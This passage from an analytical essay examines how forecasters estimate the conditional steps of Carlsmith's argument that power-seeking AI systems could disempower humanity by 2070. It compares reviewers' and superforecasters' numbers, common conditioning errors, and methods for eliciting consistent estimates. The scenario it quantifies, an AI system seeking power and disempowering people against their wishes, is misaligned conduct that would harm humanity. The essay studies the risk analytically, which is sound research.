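The two questions can have very different answers when there are many developers. If each of 20 developers has an independent 10% chance of deploying a system that causes a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 88%. A reader who pictures a typical developer might give step four a probability of 10%. That reader has assumed that the earlier steps hold but has answered a narrower question, since step four is about "some deployed APS systems" and adds up the damage from all of them.

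Lifland accepted that the decomposition "should technically be fine" but objected to what it brings to mind. Like Yudkowsky, he thought that people avoid very high probabilities, although such numbers may be right if every future developer has to be stopped. Soares similarly complained that survival depends on many things going right, while the decomposition makes it look as if only one step has to fail.

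Carlsmith replied that asking about good futures in general would bring in misuse of AI, risks from other sources and much else outside his report. But he agreed that a state where no one deploys dangerous systems matters, and that he could have stressed the need for it more. Lifland's own answers give an overall probability of 30%, with every step after the first at 75% or higher. The bias he describes may have affected other reviewers, but the table can't be used to measure it because nobody answered both forms of the question.

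### Correlation between reviewers

The LessWrong post about deferring to whoever predicted the earlier steps uses the reviewers' numbers as evidence that people underestimate how much steps depend on each other. Its writer converted each number to log odds (the logarithm of the probability divided by its complement), which spreads out values near 0% and 100%, and calculated the correlation across reviewers between the answers to each pair of steps. Most of the correlations were positive, and he highlighted the ones between steps three and five and between steps two and four. He warned that the calculation deserved almost no trust.

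The next table repeats the calculation for the nine complete rows, and then without Thorstad, whose numbers are far from everyone else's. A coefficient of 1 means that the answers rise together in a straight line, and 0 means no linear relationship.

| Pair of steps | All nine reviewers | Without Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.62 | −0.17 |
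| 2 and 5 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| 5 and 6 | −0.03 | 0.59 |
| Positive pairs out of 15 | 10 | 12 |

The correlations in both pairs that the post picked out hold up, but a single reviewer can create or hide several of the others. With nine reviewers, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and passing that test is weak evidence when there are 15 pairs to choose from.

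The larger problem is that these coefficients describe differences between people. Suppose an optimist gives 20% to each of two steps, a pessimist gives 80% to each, and both regard the steps as independent. Their answers are perfectly correlated, yet their products of 4% and 64% are right given what each believes. Conversely, if nine people all thought that step four made step five much more likely, and gave identical numbers, their answers would show no correlation despite the strong dependence each of them saw.

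The correlation does matter to someone who has to decide which reviewer to trust. A reader who trusts the optimist and the pessimist equally gives the first step a probability of 50%. If that step comes true, the pessimist's weight rises to 80%, and the probability of the second step rises to 68%. The chance of both is 34%, the average of 4% and 64%, whereas multiplying the average answers gives 25%. For the nine reviewers, averaging the numbers at each step and then multiplying gives 5.6%, while averaging their nine products gives 11.2%. Kokotajlo and Lifland account for almost three quarters of the 11.2%.

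The spread of answers at step five might be slightly better evidence that some reviewers revised too little. If they had all been weighing the same two views, supposing that alignment is hard should have brought their answers closer together. In the earlier two-view example, one forecaster gives the pessimistic view 1% and another gives it 50%. They put the chance of hard alignment at 0.7% and 30%, but after supposing it they put disempowerment at 43% and 50%. The reviewers' answers to step five run from 0.5% to 95%. Too little revision would produce that spread, but so would a real disagreement about whether people can regain control after a trillion-dollar failure, which Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith argued about at length.

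## What the superforecasters gave

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, gave nearly the same questionnaire to superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund, started the project in 2022. After the FTX cryptocurrency exchange collapsed, Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy, took over the funding. It lists the contract at $231,000.

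Twenty-one superforecasters answered the questions individually in September 2022. Good Judgment classed ten of them as AI experts and eleven as non-experts. It then posted the questions on a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another as a team and revise their numbers, and other superforecasters added forecasts. In May 2023 it reopened the questions for a last round and took the median of everyone's latest forecasts.

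| | Median of the 21 working alone | Final median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 67.5% | 80% |
| Step 2 | 85% | 90% |
| Step 3 | 50% | 58% |
| Step 4 | 30% | 25% |
| Step 5 | 13.5% | 5% |
| Step 6 | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six medians | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Median stated total | 0.3% | 1% |

The final medians are higher than Carlsmith's numbers for the first three steps and much lower for the last three. The six medians multiply to 0.2%, but the median total is 1%, about five times as high. A single person who gave these numbers would break the chain rule. To reach 1% without changing the other steps, that person would have to raise step five from 5% to about 24%.

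In the first round, the product of the medians was 0.9%, higher than the median stated total of 0.3%. Between the two rounds, the product fell and the stated total rose, so the difference between them is not always in the same direction.

### Multiplying medians

No single forecaster gave the whole row of medians. Each median is the middle answer to one question, and the forecaster in the middle on step four may be near the bottom on step five. Suppose three forecasters judge two steps, and all condition and multiply correctly. The first gives 80% and 20%, the second gives 20% and 80%, and both get a total of 16%. If the third gives 20% twice, the medians are 20% and 20%, which multiply to 4%. If the third gives 80% twice, the medians multiply to 64%. The median of the three totals is 16% in both cases.

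The first-round forecasts of all 21 people are public, so we can measure this effect. Twenty of them gave a number for every step. When we multiply each person's six numbers, the median of the 20 products is 0.14%, about a sixth of the 0.9% we get by multiplying the medians. Using medians can therefore produce a gap as large as the fivefold one in the final round. But it made the first-round estimate too high, and it would have to make the final-round estimate too low to explain that gap. Carlsmith's published table has only medians for the final round, so we can't use it to check this.

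The average of the 20 products is 1.5%, ten times their median. A reader who trusts all 20 forecasters equally should use the average, for the same reason as with the reviewers, even though two forecasters, with products of 16% and 7.8%, account for four fifths of it.

### Cumulative answers at steps five and six

Suppose the final 5% for disempowerment was cumulative, meaning the probability that steps one to five all come true. It would already include the uncertainty about the first four steps, so we should multiply it only by the 40% for step six, which gives a total of 2% instead of 0.2%. This calculation shows how much the reading matters, but it isn't evidence that the forecasters read the question that way. The stated 1% lies between the two figures, so a group in which some people answered each way could have produced it, but so could the other causes.

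In ten of the 21 rows of first-round answers, the numbers rise from step one to step four or from step four to step five, so the numbers in each of those rows can't all be marginal. Expert 6 gave 9% for step one, 2% for step four and 50% for step five, which makes sense only if the 50% is conditional on the failure in step four.

If a person's answer to step five is cumulative, it can't be higher than the product of their first four answers, assuming those are conditional. Thirteen of the 20 people with complete rows gave a higher number for step five, which leaves seven whose answers could be cumulative.

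Non-expert 5, one of the seven, gave first four numbers that multiply to 5.8% and answered 4% at step five. The total is 0.23% if the 4% is conditional and 4% if it is cumulative. The cumulative reading also implies a 69% chance of disempowerment after a trillion-dollar failure. The forecaster stated a total of 0.2%, which fits the conditional reading, but the same total could come from misreading the question and then multiplying.

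If all seven had given cumulative answers, correcting them would raise the median of the 20 products from 0.14% to 0.34%. This mistake at step five can therefore explain at most a factor of about 2.4 in the first-round median. Other mistakes are harder to rule out, because a forecaster who assumed the first four steps held but barely revised any beliefs would also pass these checks.

On step six, nine forecasters gave at least 95%, seven gave 20% or less, and four gave something in between. Among Carlsmith's earlier reviewers, only the anonymous computer scientist gave less than 50%, possibly because this reviewer gave a cumulative probability instead of a conditional one. The same explanation can account for at most three of the seven low answers here. Expert 2, expert 5 and non-expert 10 gave step six a clearly higher number than step five, which is impossible for a cumulative probability.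 Expert 7 gave step six 20%, but a cumulative answer could be at most 4%, the product of this forecaster's first five numbers.

Most of the low answers are therefore probably real opinions about step six. Carlsmith saw this step as largely philosophical, and gave that as one reason not to defer to the forecasters on it.

Expert 1, one of the three whose low answer could be cumulative, gave 0.1% for step five, 0.1% for step six and a total of 0.000009%. If both answers were cumulative, the total should have been 0.1%, about 11,000 times higher.

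### When the stated total differs from the product

Unlike Carlsmith's earlier reviewers, the superforecasters were also asked whether the estimate they got by multiplying the steps' probabilities differed significantly from their direct estimate of the same thing, and in which direction. The question began with a warning that an argument in many steps may bias people towards low overall estimates, because they may fail to condition on all the earlier steps, miss the correlations between them or avoid suitably extreme probabilities.

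This wording makes the answers hard to use as evidence of bias. It gives reasons why a multiplied estimate might be too low but none why a direct estimate might be too high, so it encourages forecasters to give a direct estimate above the multiplied one. The question also came after they had worked through all six steps, so their "direct" estimates were not independent of the multiplied ones.

Carlsmith's table has no column for the replies, but we can compare each person's stated total with the product of that person's numbers. Allowing for rounding, 13 of the 21 gave a matching total. Four gave a higher total and one a lower total. Three gave an answer too loose to compare, including non-expert 3, who wrote "Less than 1%". The next table covers the other seven people without a matching total.

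| Forecaster | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Product of all six steps | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 4 | 7% | 5% | 6% | 0.007% | 5% |
| Expert 9 | 40% | 15% | 10% | 0.4% | 15% |
| Expert 10 | 0.054% | 29% | 78% | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Non-expert 1 | 50% | 20% | 98% | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 100% | 20% | 99% | 16% | 12% |
| Non-expert 8 | 5% | under 0.5% | under 0.5%, or 5% | below 0.00004% | well below 0.5% |
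| Non-expert 10 | 3% | 0.5% | 20% | 0.0002% | 20%, or around 0% |

The case for a cumulative reading is strongest for Expert 4. If the 7%, 5% and 6% are conditional, this forecaster's first four numbers multiply to 2.4%, and the last two steps can't raise that to the stated total of 5%. If they are cumulative, they nearly fit the total, though a cumulative probability can't rise from 5% to 6%. Expert 4 declined to make the review public.

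Expert 9's answers are more puzzling. The stated total and the answer to step five are both 15%. They would match if the 15% were cumulative and nearly every disempowerment were a catastrophe, but the 10% for step six contradicts that. A forecaster who trusted a direct estimate of 15% and ignored the product of the steps would have given the same numbers.

Non-expert 1 raised their total by a factor of 1.8, much as Kokotajlo had raised his from 44% to 65%. Non-expert 6, who gave 100% to steps three and four, lowered theirs. Expert 10 gave two sets of forecasts, one for each of two definitions of strategic awareness. The row for this expert averages the two sets, and a product of averages need not match an average of totals.

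Non-expert 10's two totals suggest that the final question was ambiguous as well. "Around 0%" agrees with the product, while 20% is the same as this forecaster's answer to step six. Perhaps the forecaster was unsure whether a question about worlds where all the steps are true asked for the chance of reaching such a world or the chance of catastrophe once in it. If so, the forecaster added a condition that the question didn't have, which is the opposite of the usual misreading.

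Non-expert 8 also gave two numbers, this time for step six. Good Judgment's data originally listed 0.01% for several of this forecaster's answers, but Carlsmith replaced them after deciding that the written review supported looser estimates. The two new numbers make sense if one is cumulative and the other is conditional on disempowerment. The forecaster put disempowerment below 0.5%, so the cumulative probability of step six must also be below 0.5%. The 5% is too high to be cumulative, but it could be the probability of step six given that disempowerment has happened. Alternatively, the two numbers could be for two meanings of "existential catastrophe", such as extinction and a loss of control that people survive. The total, "well below 0.5%", is compatible with either explanation.

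These adjustments had little effect on the first-round median, which is 0.14% for the products and about 0.25% for the stated totals. If forecasters in the final round adjusted their totals no more often than in the first round, the adjustments can't explain a fivefold gap. They may have adjusted more after discussing the bias as a team. Some may also have revised a step but not their total, and the old total would still count because Good Judgment used each person's latest forecast on each question. Old totals can't be the whole explanation, because many totals must be new for the median to have risen from 0.3% to 1%.

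### The route through AGI

Good Judgment asked the same forecasters four further questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the final round, their median estimate of the chance that AGI would exist was 12% by the start of 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. For the fourth question, they assumed that AGI would exist by 2070. Their median estimate was then a 6% chance that humanity would go extinct, or have its potential drastically curtailed, by 2200 because it lost control of AGI.

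Multiplying 40% by 6% gives 2.4%, which is more than twice the stated total for Carlsmith's six steps and about eleven times the product of the medians for those steps. The 2.4% is also a product of medians, so it may not be the middle forecaster's total either.

Part of the difference comes from the dates. Carlsmith's steps must all happen by 2070, while the AGI question allows another 130 years for a catastrophe. If every catastrophe in the 1% happens in a world with AGI, the remaining 1.4 percentage points of risk fall between 2070 and 2200. If 0.2% is right instead, more than nine tenths of the risk comes after 2070. A forecaster could consistently hold either view.

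The two routes also start from different technologies. The forecasters gave an 80% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 and a 40% chance that AGI would exist by then. Carlsmith pointed out that the two figures are compatible, since an APS system needs to outperform people only at some important tasks, but he wondered whether the definitions justify so large a gap. Worlds with APS systems and no AGI contribute to the six-step total but not to the 2.4%, while the AGI question includes catastrophes that skip step two or step three, which the six-step total leaves out. Because these differences work in opposite directions, we can't use either total as a limit on the other.

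A mistake in conditioning matters less on the AGI route, because that route has only one condition. Suppose the forecasters ignored it, and 6% was their probability of this catastrophe without assuming AGI. The catastrophe can't happen without AGI, so the right total would be at most 6%, and multiplying by 40% would have lowered it by a factor of 2.5 at most. The cumulative reading of step five changes the six-step total by a factor of ten. The AGI condition was also short and came at the start of the question, which probably made it harder to overlook.

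Differences in definition can change an estimate as much as any of these errors. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, expected a 50% chance of "advanced AI" by 2060 but only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, under a definition based on cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour. Replacing the 40% with their 13% would cut the 2.4% to 0.8%, but the result would be meaningless, because the 6% was conditional on AGI as Good Judgment's forecasters understood it. A stricter definition supposes a more capable technology, which may be more dangerous, so the 6% would need to be estimated again.

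Another group met in April and May 2023 and estimated a similar risk directly. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, also from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that a sceptical group of nine superforecasters and two domain experts put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%. They spent a median of about 80 hours on the project. Their figure is below both the 1% and the 0.2%, even though it covers 30 more years than Carlsmith's steps. The institute had recruited them because they strongly disagreed with a group worried about AI, so they don't represent superforecasters in general. Still, their answer shows that people who estimate the risk in one question don't necessarily get a higher number than people who multiply the probabilities of separate steps.

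### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

The most comparable recent panel is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts and superforecasters repeatedly. Its members now expect AI to matter more than they did when the panel began. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) compares the same people's answers in the first and eighth waves. In the first wave, the largest share of superforecasters (38%) thought AI would most likely be the technology of the decade. By the eighth, the largest share (43%) thought it would most likely be the technology of the century.

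The panel also forecast when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert on the panel expected it by 2050. We can estimate a roughly comparable date from the 2023 forecasts. With a 60% probability of AGI by 2100, the median date given arrival by then is the year when the unconditional probability reaches 30%. Interpolating linearly between 12% by 2043 and 40% by 2070 gives about 2060. The experts' date is about ten years earlier, but they are not superforecasters, and the panel uses a different test for AGI.

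An earlier arrival date would affect the two routes differently. The forecasters already put step one at 80%, so raising the probability that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 to 100% would multiply the six-step total by only 1.25. On the AGI route, raising the first probability to 100% would multiply the total by 2.5. Earlier arrival would also leave more years before 2070 for steps four to six, so a forecaster who expected it would have to reconsider those conditional probabilities too. We can't tell from the panel's answers about timing and importance whether superforecasters today would still put disempowerment at 5%, given the first four steps.

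## Estimates published or quoted without their conditions

People who fill in a questionnaire on Carlsmith's steps can see the conditions, but people who later read the argument or its numbers in another paper or a list of forecasts may not. Whether this matters depends on how they use the argument or numbers.

### Thorstad's unconditional version

Thorstad reproduces Carlsmith's six steps in his 2026 paper on instrumental convergence. He explains in a footnote that he treats them as unconditional claims, whereas Carlsmith made each one conditional on those before it.

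The change does not weaken his argument. For someone who asserts every claim outright, "A" and "B" are equivalent to "A" and "if A, then B", because conditioning on something already certain leaves probabilities unchanged. The two versions differ only when the earlier steps are uncertain, and the difference matters only to someone calculating an overall probability.

Thorstad questions the usual reasons for believing Carlsmith's steps three and four, but doesn't calculate a probability. Both steps rely on the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, and he objects that agents don't do whatever it takes to get everything useful to them. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. To support the two steps, somebody would have to show that many AI systems would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity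 permanently. The objection is just as strong if we assume that APS systems are feasible and that people have reason to build them, since neither assumption implies anything about how far the systems would go.

Assuming that step three is true does make a difference. Thorstad notes that a system could count as misaligned because it cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. But Carlsmith's step three is about systems that seek power in unintended ways, so anyone who assumes it has already granted part of what Thorstad disputes. A critic who attacked only step four would have to keep that condition in mind. Thorstad attacks both steps, so he never has to grant step three.

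His version would cause trouble as a questionnaire. Step five, "This problem will scale to the full disempowerment of humanity", refers back to the earlier steps but isn't worded as conditional on them. Someone who agreed with all of Carlsmith's numbers, and with the earlier assumptions about accidents and curiosity, could reasonably answer 6% instead of 40%. Printing Carlsmith's numbers beside the unconditional wording would mislead in the other direction, because he would seem to give trillion-dollar damage from power-seeking AI a 65% chance by 2070, although on the same assumptions his numbers imply about 16%.

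### A median date of 2050

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's median date of 2050 for AGI is conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, but the date is easy to quote without that condition. In *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, the median expert gives the condition an 80% chance of being met. The test for AGI is demanding because the AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

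Someone who gave both of these answers would put the probability of AGI by 2050 at

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

A headline such as "Experts expect AGI by 2050" would suggest a 50% chance of AGI by that date. This person's unconditional probability reaches 50% only when their probability conditional on AGI arriving before 2100 reaches 62.5%. That happens in about 2062 if the probability after 2050 is spread evenly over the rest of the century, and somewhat sooner if more of it falls soon after 2050.

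Here a conditional probability has replaced an unconditional one, the reverse of the usual mistake. AGI can't arrive by 2050 without arriving by 2100, so the quoted figure is too high by a factor of 1.25, which is 1 divided by the probability of the condition. Using the 50% as the first step of a risk argument would make the whole product too high by the same factor. The error is larger when the condition is less likely. Quoting the 6% from Good Judgment's superforecasters without its condition, AGI by 2070, would overstate their estimate of the risk by a factor of 2.5.

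The 40% is itself only approximate, because it multiplies two medians, which may come from different experts.

Dates with different conditions can also end up side by side. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) list expected arrival dates for transformative AI, which they define as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. The dates run from 2027 to 2047. The latest comes from a survey that told AI researchers to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption. The superforecasters on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel also have a median date of 2047, but theirs is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The survey's date leaves out the chance that a war or a collapse stops research, and the superforecasters' date leaves out the chance that AGI arrives after 2100 or never.

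A summary can also misstate what a question asked. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier report on the same panel after critics showed that it had misdescribed a question about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. The panelists had predicted how people on the panel would judge the progress, rather than giving their own probabilities for the three scenarios. They also could not reject all three, so their answers assumed that one of the three would be the best description. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* similarly said that the institute's blog post on a February 2026 survey left out nuance from the full report. The survey asked when AI would beat superforecasters on a forecasting benchmark, and Good Judgment is not a neutral critic because it works with superforecasters.

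### Ten steps to transformative AGI

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* states its condition, but there is dispute over whether its numbers are consistent with it. The paper covers only the first step of a risk argument, whether AI that can do nearly all human work for less than $25 an hour will arrive by 2043.

| Step | Probability given the earlier steps | Cumulative probability |
|---|---|---|
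| 1. Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| 2. A way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| 3. Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| 4. Cheap, good robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| 5. Massive growth in chip and power production | 46% | 1.1% |
| 6. No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
| 7. No derailment by delays that AI causes | 90% | 0.67% |
| 8. No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
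| 9. No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% |
| 10. No derailment by severe depressions | 95% | 0.40% |

The ten numbers multiply to 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders believe they have avoided two errors in such estimates, overlooking parallel routes and drifting towards unconditional probabilities. Some of their numbers support this. Their 46% for step five is conditional, and they say the unconditional figure would be substantially lower, because a world on track for transformative AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's world does. They also think such a world would run higher risks of war and restrictive regulation, so assuming that earlier steps succeed can lower the probability of a later one.

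Readers found estimates that did not seem fully conditional on the earlier steps. Much of the war estimate is about Taiwan, which is crucial to today's chip supply, and one reader pointed out that Taiwan should matter far less once chip production has grown massively, as step five supposes. Sanders called this "a great criticism" and accepted that the odds might be too high because they were anchored to today's distribution of production. Another reader noticed that the paper gave depressions an ordinary rate of 10% over 20 years and a probability of about 10% in a world on track to transformative AGI. The second figure is about the same as the first despite the many surprising successes that such a world assumes, which suggests that it is a marginal probability.

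These slips can't have changed the total much. Raising the war step from 70% to 100% would bring the total to 0.57%, and raising all five derailment steps to 100% would bring it to 1.1%. A larger change would have to come from the first five steps.

The reader who raised Taiwan also questioned the order of events. They argued that if steps one to five have only a 1% chance of happening by 2043, they will probably happen shortly before then, if at all, which leaves little time for anything to go wrong afterwards. Yet the last five numbers imply a 62% chance of derailment. Sanders answered that derailments happen before transformative AGI, and that once steps one to five have happened, "It's already done." He explained that the first five numbers give the chance of transformative AGI assuming no derailments, and the last five give the chance of avoiding derailment in a world that is otherwise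 on track.

The restated chain is valid, but it differs from the one in the list. If steps one to five really have happened, steps six to ten should each be 100%, and the total is 1.1%. To get 0.4%, we have to read the first five as claims about what would happen in a world without derailments, a condition the list doesn't mention.

The restatement also makes the numbers harder to reuse. A world "on track" might have been due to succeed in 2032 or in December 2043, and a three-year delay from a war in 2030 would derail only the second. Sanders expected success to come late if it came at all, and agreed that derailment would be much harder if transformative AGI turned out to be easy. The paper invites readers to substitute their own numbers, but readers who give the first five steps much higher probabilities probably also expect success earlier, so they would need to change the last five too.

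The argument over depressions raised the question of how much help from AI a forecaster may assume. The second reader thought that a world about to have transformative AGI would already have very useful AI systems in 2030 and 2035, which would make a derailing depression less likely. Sanders agreed that progress would be gradual, but he objected to assuming that an AGI speeds up the construction of the chips needed to train it, which would be "putting the cart before the horse." A forecaster can assume help only from AI systems that would exist before that training. Sanders and the second reader disagreed about how much those earlier systems would speed things up.

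Christiano had a different objection, which better conditioning can't meet. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above average by requiring each of the five to be above average. If the quantities are independent and each is equally likely to fall on either side, the sum is above average half the time, but all five are above average only 1 time in 32. Each factor in that calculation is a correct conditional probability, because supposing that four quantities are high leaves the fifth at 50%. The product is therefore the correct probability that all five are high, but the sum can be above average without that. Similarly, better algorithms can make up for scarce chips, so a shortfall at one step needn't prevent the outcome. Sanders replied that the paper multiplies conditional probabilities and that its cost estimate already averages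 over a wide range of computing needs. Christiano conceded that part of his criticism of the cost step had been unfair, but he still thought that the method treated things that make AGI harder as if they made it impossible. The two agreed that their main disagreement was probably about how fast AI would improve itself.

The reader who questioned the order of events put numbers on the missing routes. Besides derailments, there could be "rerailments" that push a lagging world over the line, such as an international race, a surge of investment or an expensive AGI that makes scientific breakthroughs. Giving each of three such events a 5% chance makes the probability of success in a world that is not on track about 14%. The total then becomes

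0.01 × 0.38 + 0.99 × 0.14 = 0.14

or about 35 times the paper's figure. At 1% each, the total is still over 3%. The 14% is the probability of the outcome given that the main route fails, which a single chain leaves out. The 5% figures were only an illustration, and the reader accepted that rerailment would be harder than derailment if most worlds miss 2043 by decades. Sanders agreed that including these scenarios gives much higher numbers and called it very reasonable to do so.

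The 0.4% is easy to misuse in a risk argument, even when quoted with its date. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave substantially higher odds after 2043, and their definition excludes expensive superhuman AGI. APS systems face a lower bar, so they could exist and do great harm even if several of the ten steps fail. Replacing Carlsmith's 65% for step one with 0.4% would cut his total to 0.03%, but his other five numbers would no longer fit, because they assume that APS systems are feasible by 2070.

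### Two ways of splitting the risk

In a paper that first appeared in 2025, Growiec and Prettner distinguish two probabilities that discussions of AI risk often conflate. In a footnote, they write p(doom) for the chance of human extinction this century and p(doom|TAI) for the chance of extinction after transformative AI arrives. If the second were 10%, a figure chosen here for illustration, someone who gives transformative AI an 80% chance of arriving this century should put the chance of extinction by this route at 8%. Someone who gives it a 0.4% chance of arriving by 2043 should put the chance of extinction by this route at 0.04% by that year.

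The two probabilities also need to cover the same period. The first covers the years up to 2100, but the footnote gives no end date for the second, and in some of the paper's scenarios extinction comes long after AI has taken control. If p(doom|TAI) includes the 22nd century, multiplying it by the chance of transformative AI before 2100 would give too high a figure for this century.

Which probability a person needs depends on the decision. Growiec and Prettner find that a planner acting for humanity might refuse to develop transformative AI if the extinction risk can't be reduced to zero. This planner needs p(doom|TAI), the risk of going ahead. Using p(doom) would make development look safer simply because the technology might never arrive.

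Growiec and Prettner's account of AI takeover differs from Carlsmith's step five. They expect AI systems to take over important decisions once transformative AI exists, partly because firms that keep slow human decision-makers would lose to those that don't, and they expect the change to be irreversible. But in their best scenario the AI in charge is benevolent and people flourish. Carlsmith's 95% for step six is conditional on AI systems having seized power against human wishes and done a trillion dollars of damage. Raising his step five to 100% because Growiec and Prettner expect a takeover would lift his total to about 13%, but that total still includes the 95%, which doesn't apply to a takeover that might be benign.

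Sienicki and Sienicki set out more detailed conditions in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) but give no probability of extinction. Their main example moves from a hazardous AI process to real-world effects, large-scale spread, failed intervention, a civilisation-wide catastrophe, failed recovery and finally an existential outcome. They write that every transition needs its own argument and that evidence for one doesn't automatically support the whole pathway. They also distinguish the ability to prevent a catastrophe from the ability to recover from one, but warn that both may depend on the same institutions. Anyone who assigns probabilities to these steps should therefore estimate the chance of recovery only for worlds where prevention has already failed, and those worlds probably have weaker institutions than average.

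They reject a single multiplication of capability, autonomy, access and other factors because different pathways depend on different factors. For example, a person can cause great harm with an AI system that has little autonomy, and people could lose control gradually without a catastrophe first. Each pathway would need its own chain, and some chains could begin partway along the main sequence. Adding the pathways' totals would double-count worlds in which more than one pathway succeeds. If three pathways had probabilities of 3%, 2% and 2%, the chance that at least one leads to an existential outcome would be between 3% and 7%, depending on how much they overlap.

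## Ways to obtain and check conditional estimates

Most of the errors described so far happen when a person answers a different question from the one the chain needs. A researcher can word the questions to make misreading less likely, or ask for extra estimates and check whether they are consistent.

### Counting futures

The researcher asks the person to imagine 10,000 possible futures and say how many have feasible APS systems by 2070, how many of those also have strong incentives to build them, and so on. Someone who agreed with Carlsmith would answer 6,500, 5,200, 2,080, 1,352, 541 and 514. Dividing each count by the one before it gives conditional probabilities of 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95% for steps two to six.

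The cumulative reading is correct in this format, although it gives wrong results in a chain of conditional questions. If a count rises from one step to the next, the researcher can see that something is wrong. With a small number of futures, rounding distorts the individual steps. With only 100, the counts would be 65, 52, 21, 14, 5 and 5, which makes step six look certain, although the overall estimate is still 5%.

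In the counting format, the overall estimate is the last count, so errors at earlier steps don't affect it. But this makes the format little more than a direct estimate preceded by five other questions, and people tend to overestimate how often several things happen together. The format also gets conditional probabilities by dividing one answer by another. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment with coloured shapes, this gave much worse results than asking for the conditional probabilities directly.

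Nobody can inspect 10,000 futures, and *Forecasting the way I think about it*, a post by a forecaster at the Forecasting Research Institute, acknowledges that imagining all the worlds is impossible. A count of 541 is another way of stating a probability, so the person still needs some basis for it.

The format is more useful if forecasters also estimate how many of the other 9,486 futures end in the same kind of catastrophe by another route. Carlsmith's extra percentage point or two corresponds to 100 to 200 futures.

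### News from a dated future

Another way is to write the earlier steps as a news report. For step five, the report might say that it is March 2052, that companies have been selling APS systems for five years, that engineers still can't build ones that reliably stay under control, and that such systems did $1.2 trillion of damage last year by seeking power. The forecaster then gives a new forecast for 2070, which goes into the chain without adjustment. This resembles Byrnes's advice to imagine living in the world where the earlier steps have come true. It should make a marginal answer less likely, because few people would read about the damage and then forecast as if it had not happened.

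Any report that the condition has been met includes details the condition leaves out, such as the date. Suppose a person thinks disempowerment by 2070 has a 60% chance if the damage comes in 2040, 40% if it comes in 2055 and 15% if it comes in 2066. If they weight these dates 30%, 40% and 30%, their conditional probability is 38.5%. A questionnaire that used only the 2040 report would get 60%, which would raise the total from 4.9% to 7.7% with Carlsmith's other numbers.

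The remedy is to write several reports that all meet the condition and ask the person to weight each one by its probability *given* that the earlier steps come true. The researcher's choice of reports can influence the answer, so a set written by someone who expects disaster may give a different number from a set written by a sceptic.

### Four answers that have to agree

The law of total probability connects four numbers: the probability that the earlier steps all hold, the probability of the next step if they do, its probability if they don't all hold, and its marginal probability. Any three determine the fourth, so a researcher who asks for all four can check whether they are consistent. The first column shows an invented respondent's answers for step four.

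| Question | First answer | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is it that steps one to three all hold? | 20% | 20% |
| If they do, how likely is step four? | 25% | 60% |
| If at least one fails, how likely is step four? | 5% | 5% |
| How likely is step four, with nothing supposed? | 20% | 16% |
| *Marginal probability implied by the first three answers* | *9%* | *16%* |

Her first three answers imply 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 9%, but she said 20%. At least one number has to move. If she changes only one, her options are to

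- raise the 25% to 80%
- raise the 5% to about 19%
- raise her 20% for the earlier steps to 75%
- lower her marginal 20% to 9%.

The researcher shows her these and asks which she finds easiest to believe. She rejects 75% because she doubts the earlier steps. She also rejects 19%, since in many cases where an earlier step fails, nobody can build APS systems. Considering the other two, she realises that her answer of 25% still assumed developers who mostly have alignment under control. She raises the 25% to 60% and lowers the marginal estimate to 16%, which makes her four estimates consistent. If she gives 40% and 95% for the last two steps, her total rises from 1.9% to 4.6%.

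She could just as consistently have lowered the marginal figure to 9% and kept a total of 1.9%. The test shows that her numbers conflict, and she has to decide which to revise.

Some people will pass a consistency check without conditioning. Someone who answers 20% to every question about step four, whatever they are told to suppose, is consistent, because a person who thinks step four is independent of the other steps would give the same answers. The researcher therefore has to ask why the answers are the same.

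The gap can also look small at the late steps, where a mistake matters most. Suppose someone agrees with Carlsmith but gives the marginal 6% for step six instead of the conditional 95%. The first five steps all hold 5.4% of the time, and step six has about a 0.9% chance when they don't. Using 6% as the conditional probability therefore implies a marginal probability of 1.2%, not the stated 6%. A researcher who looks for differences of ten percentage points would miss this gap, which is much easier to see as a ratio of about five to one.

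For a six-step argument, the test adds two questions at each step after the first, so the person gives 16 numbers instead of six. The test works better if the person answers the questions separately, because someone who sees all four numbers for a step on one page can do the arithmetic and adjust whichever is most convenient. A language model can answer each question in a new session without access to its earlier answers, but people can't forget theirs in the same way.

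### Direct and multiplied estimates

Asking for the final figure directly as well as step by step takes only one more question, but a difference between the two answers is hard to interpret because both can be wrong. In the earlier example of random error, the same person's multiplied estimate was far too low and their direct estimate was far too high.

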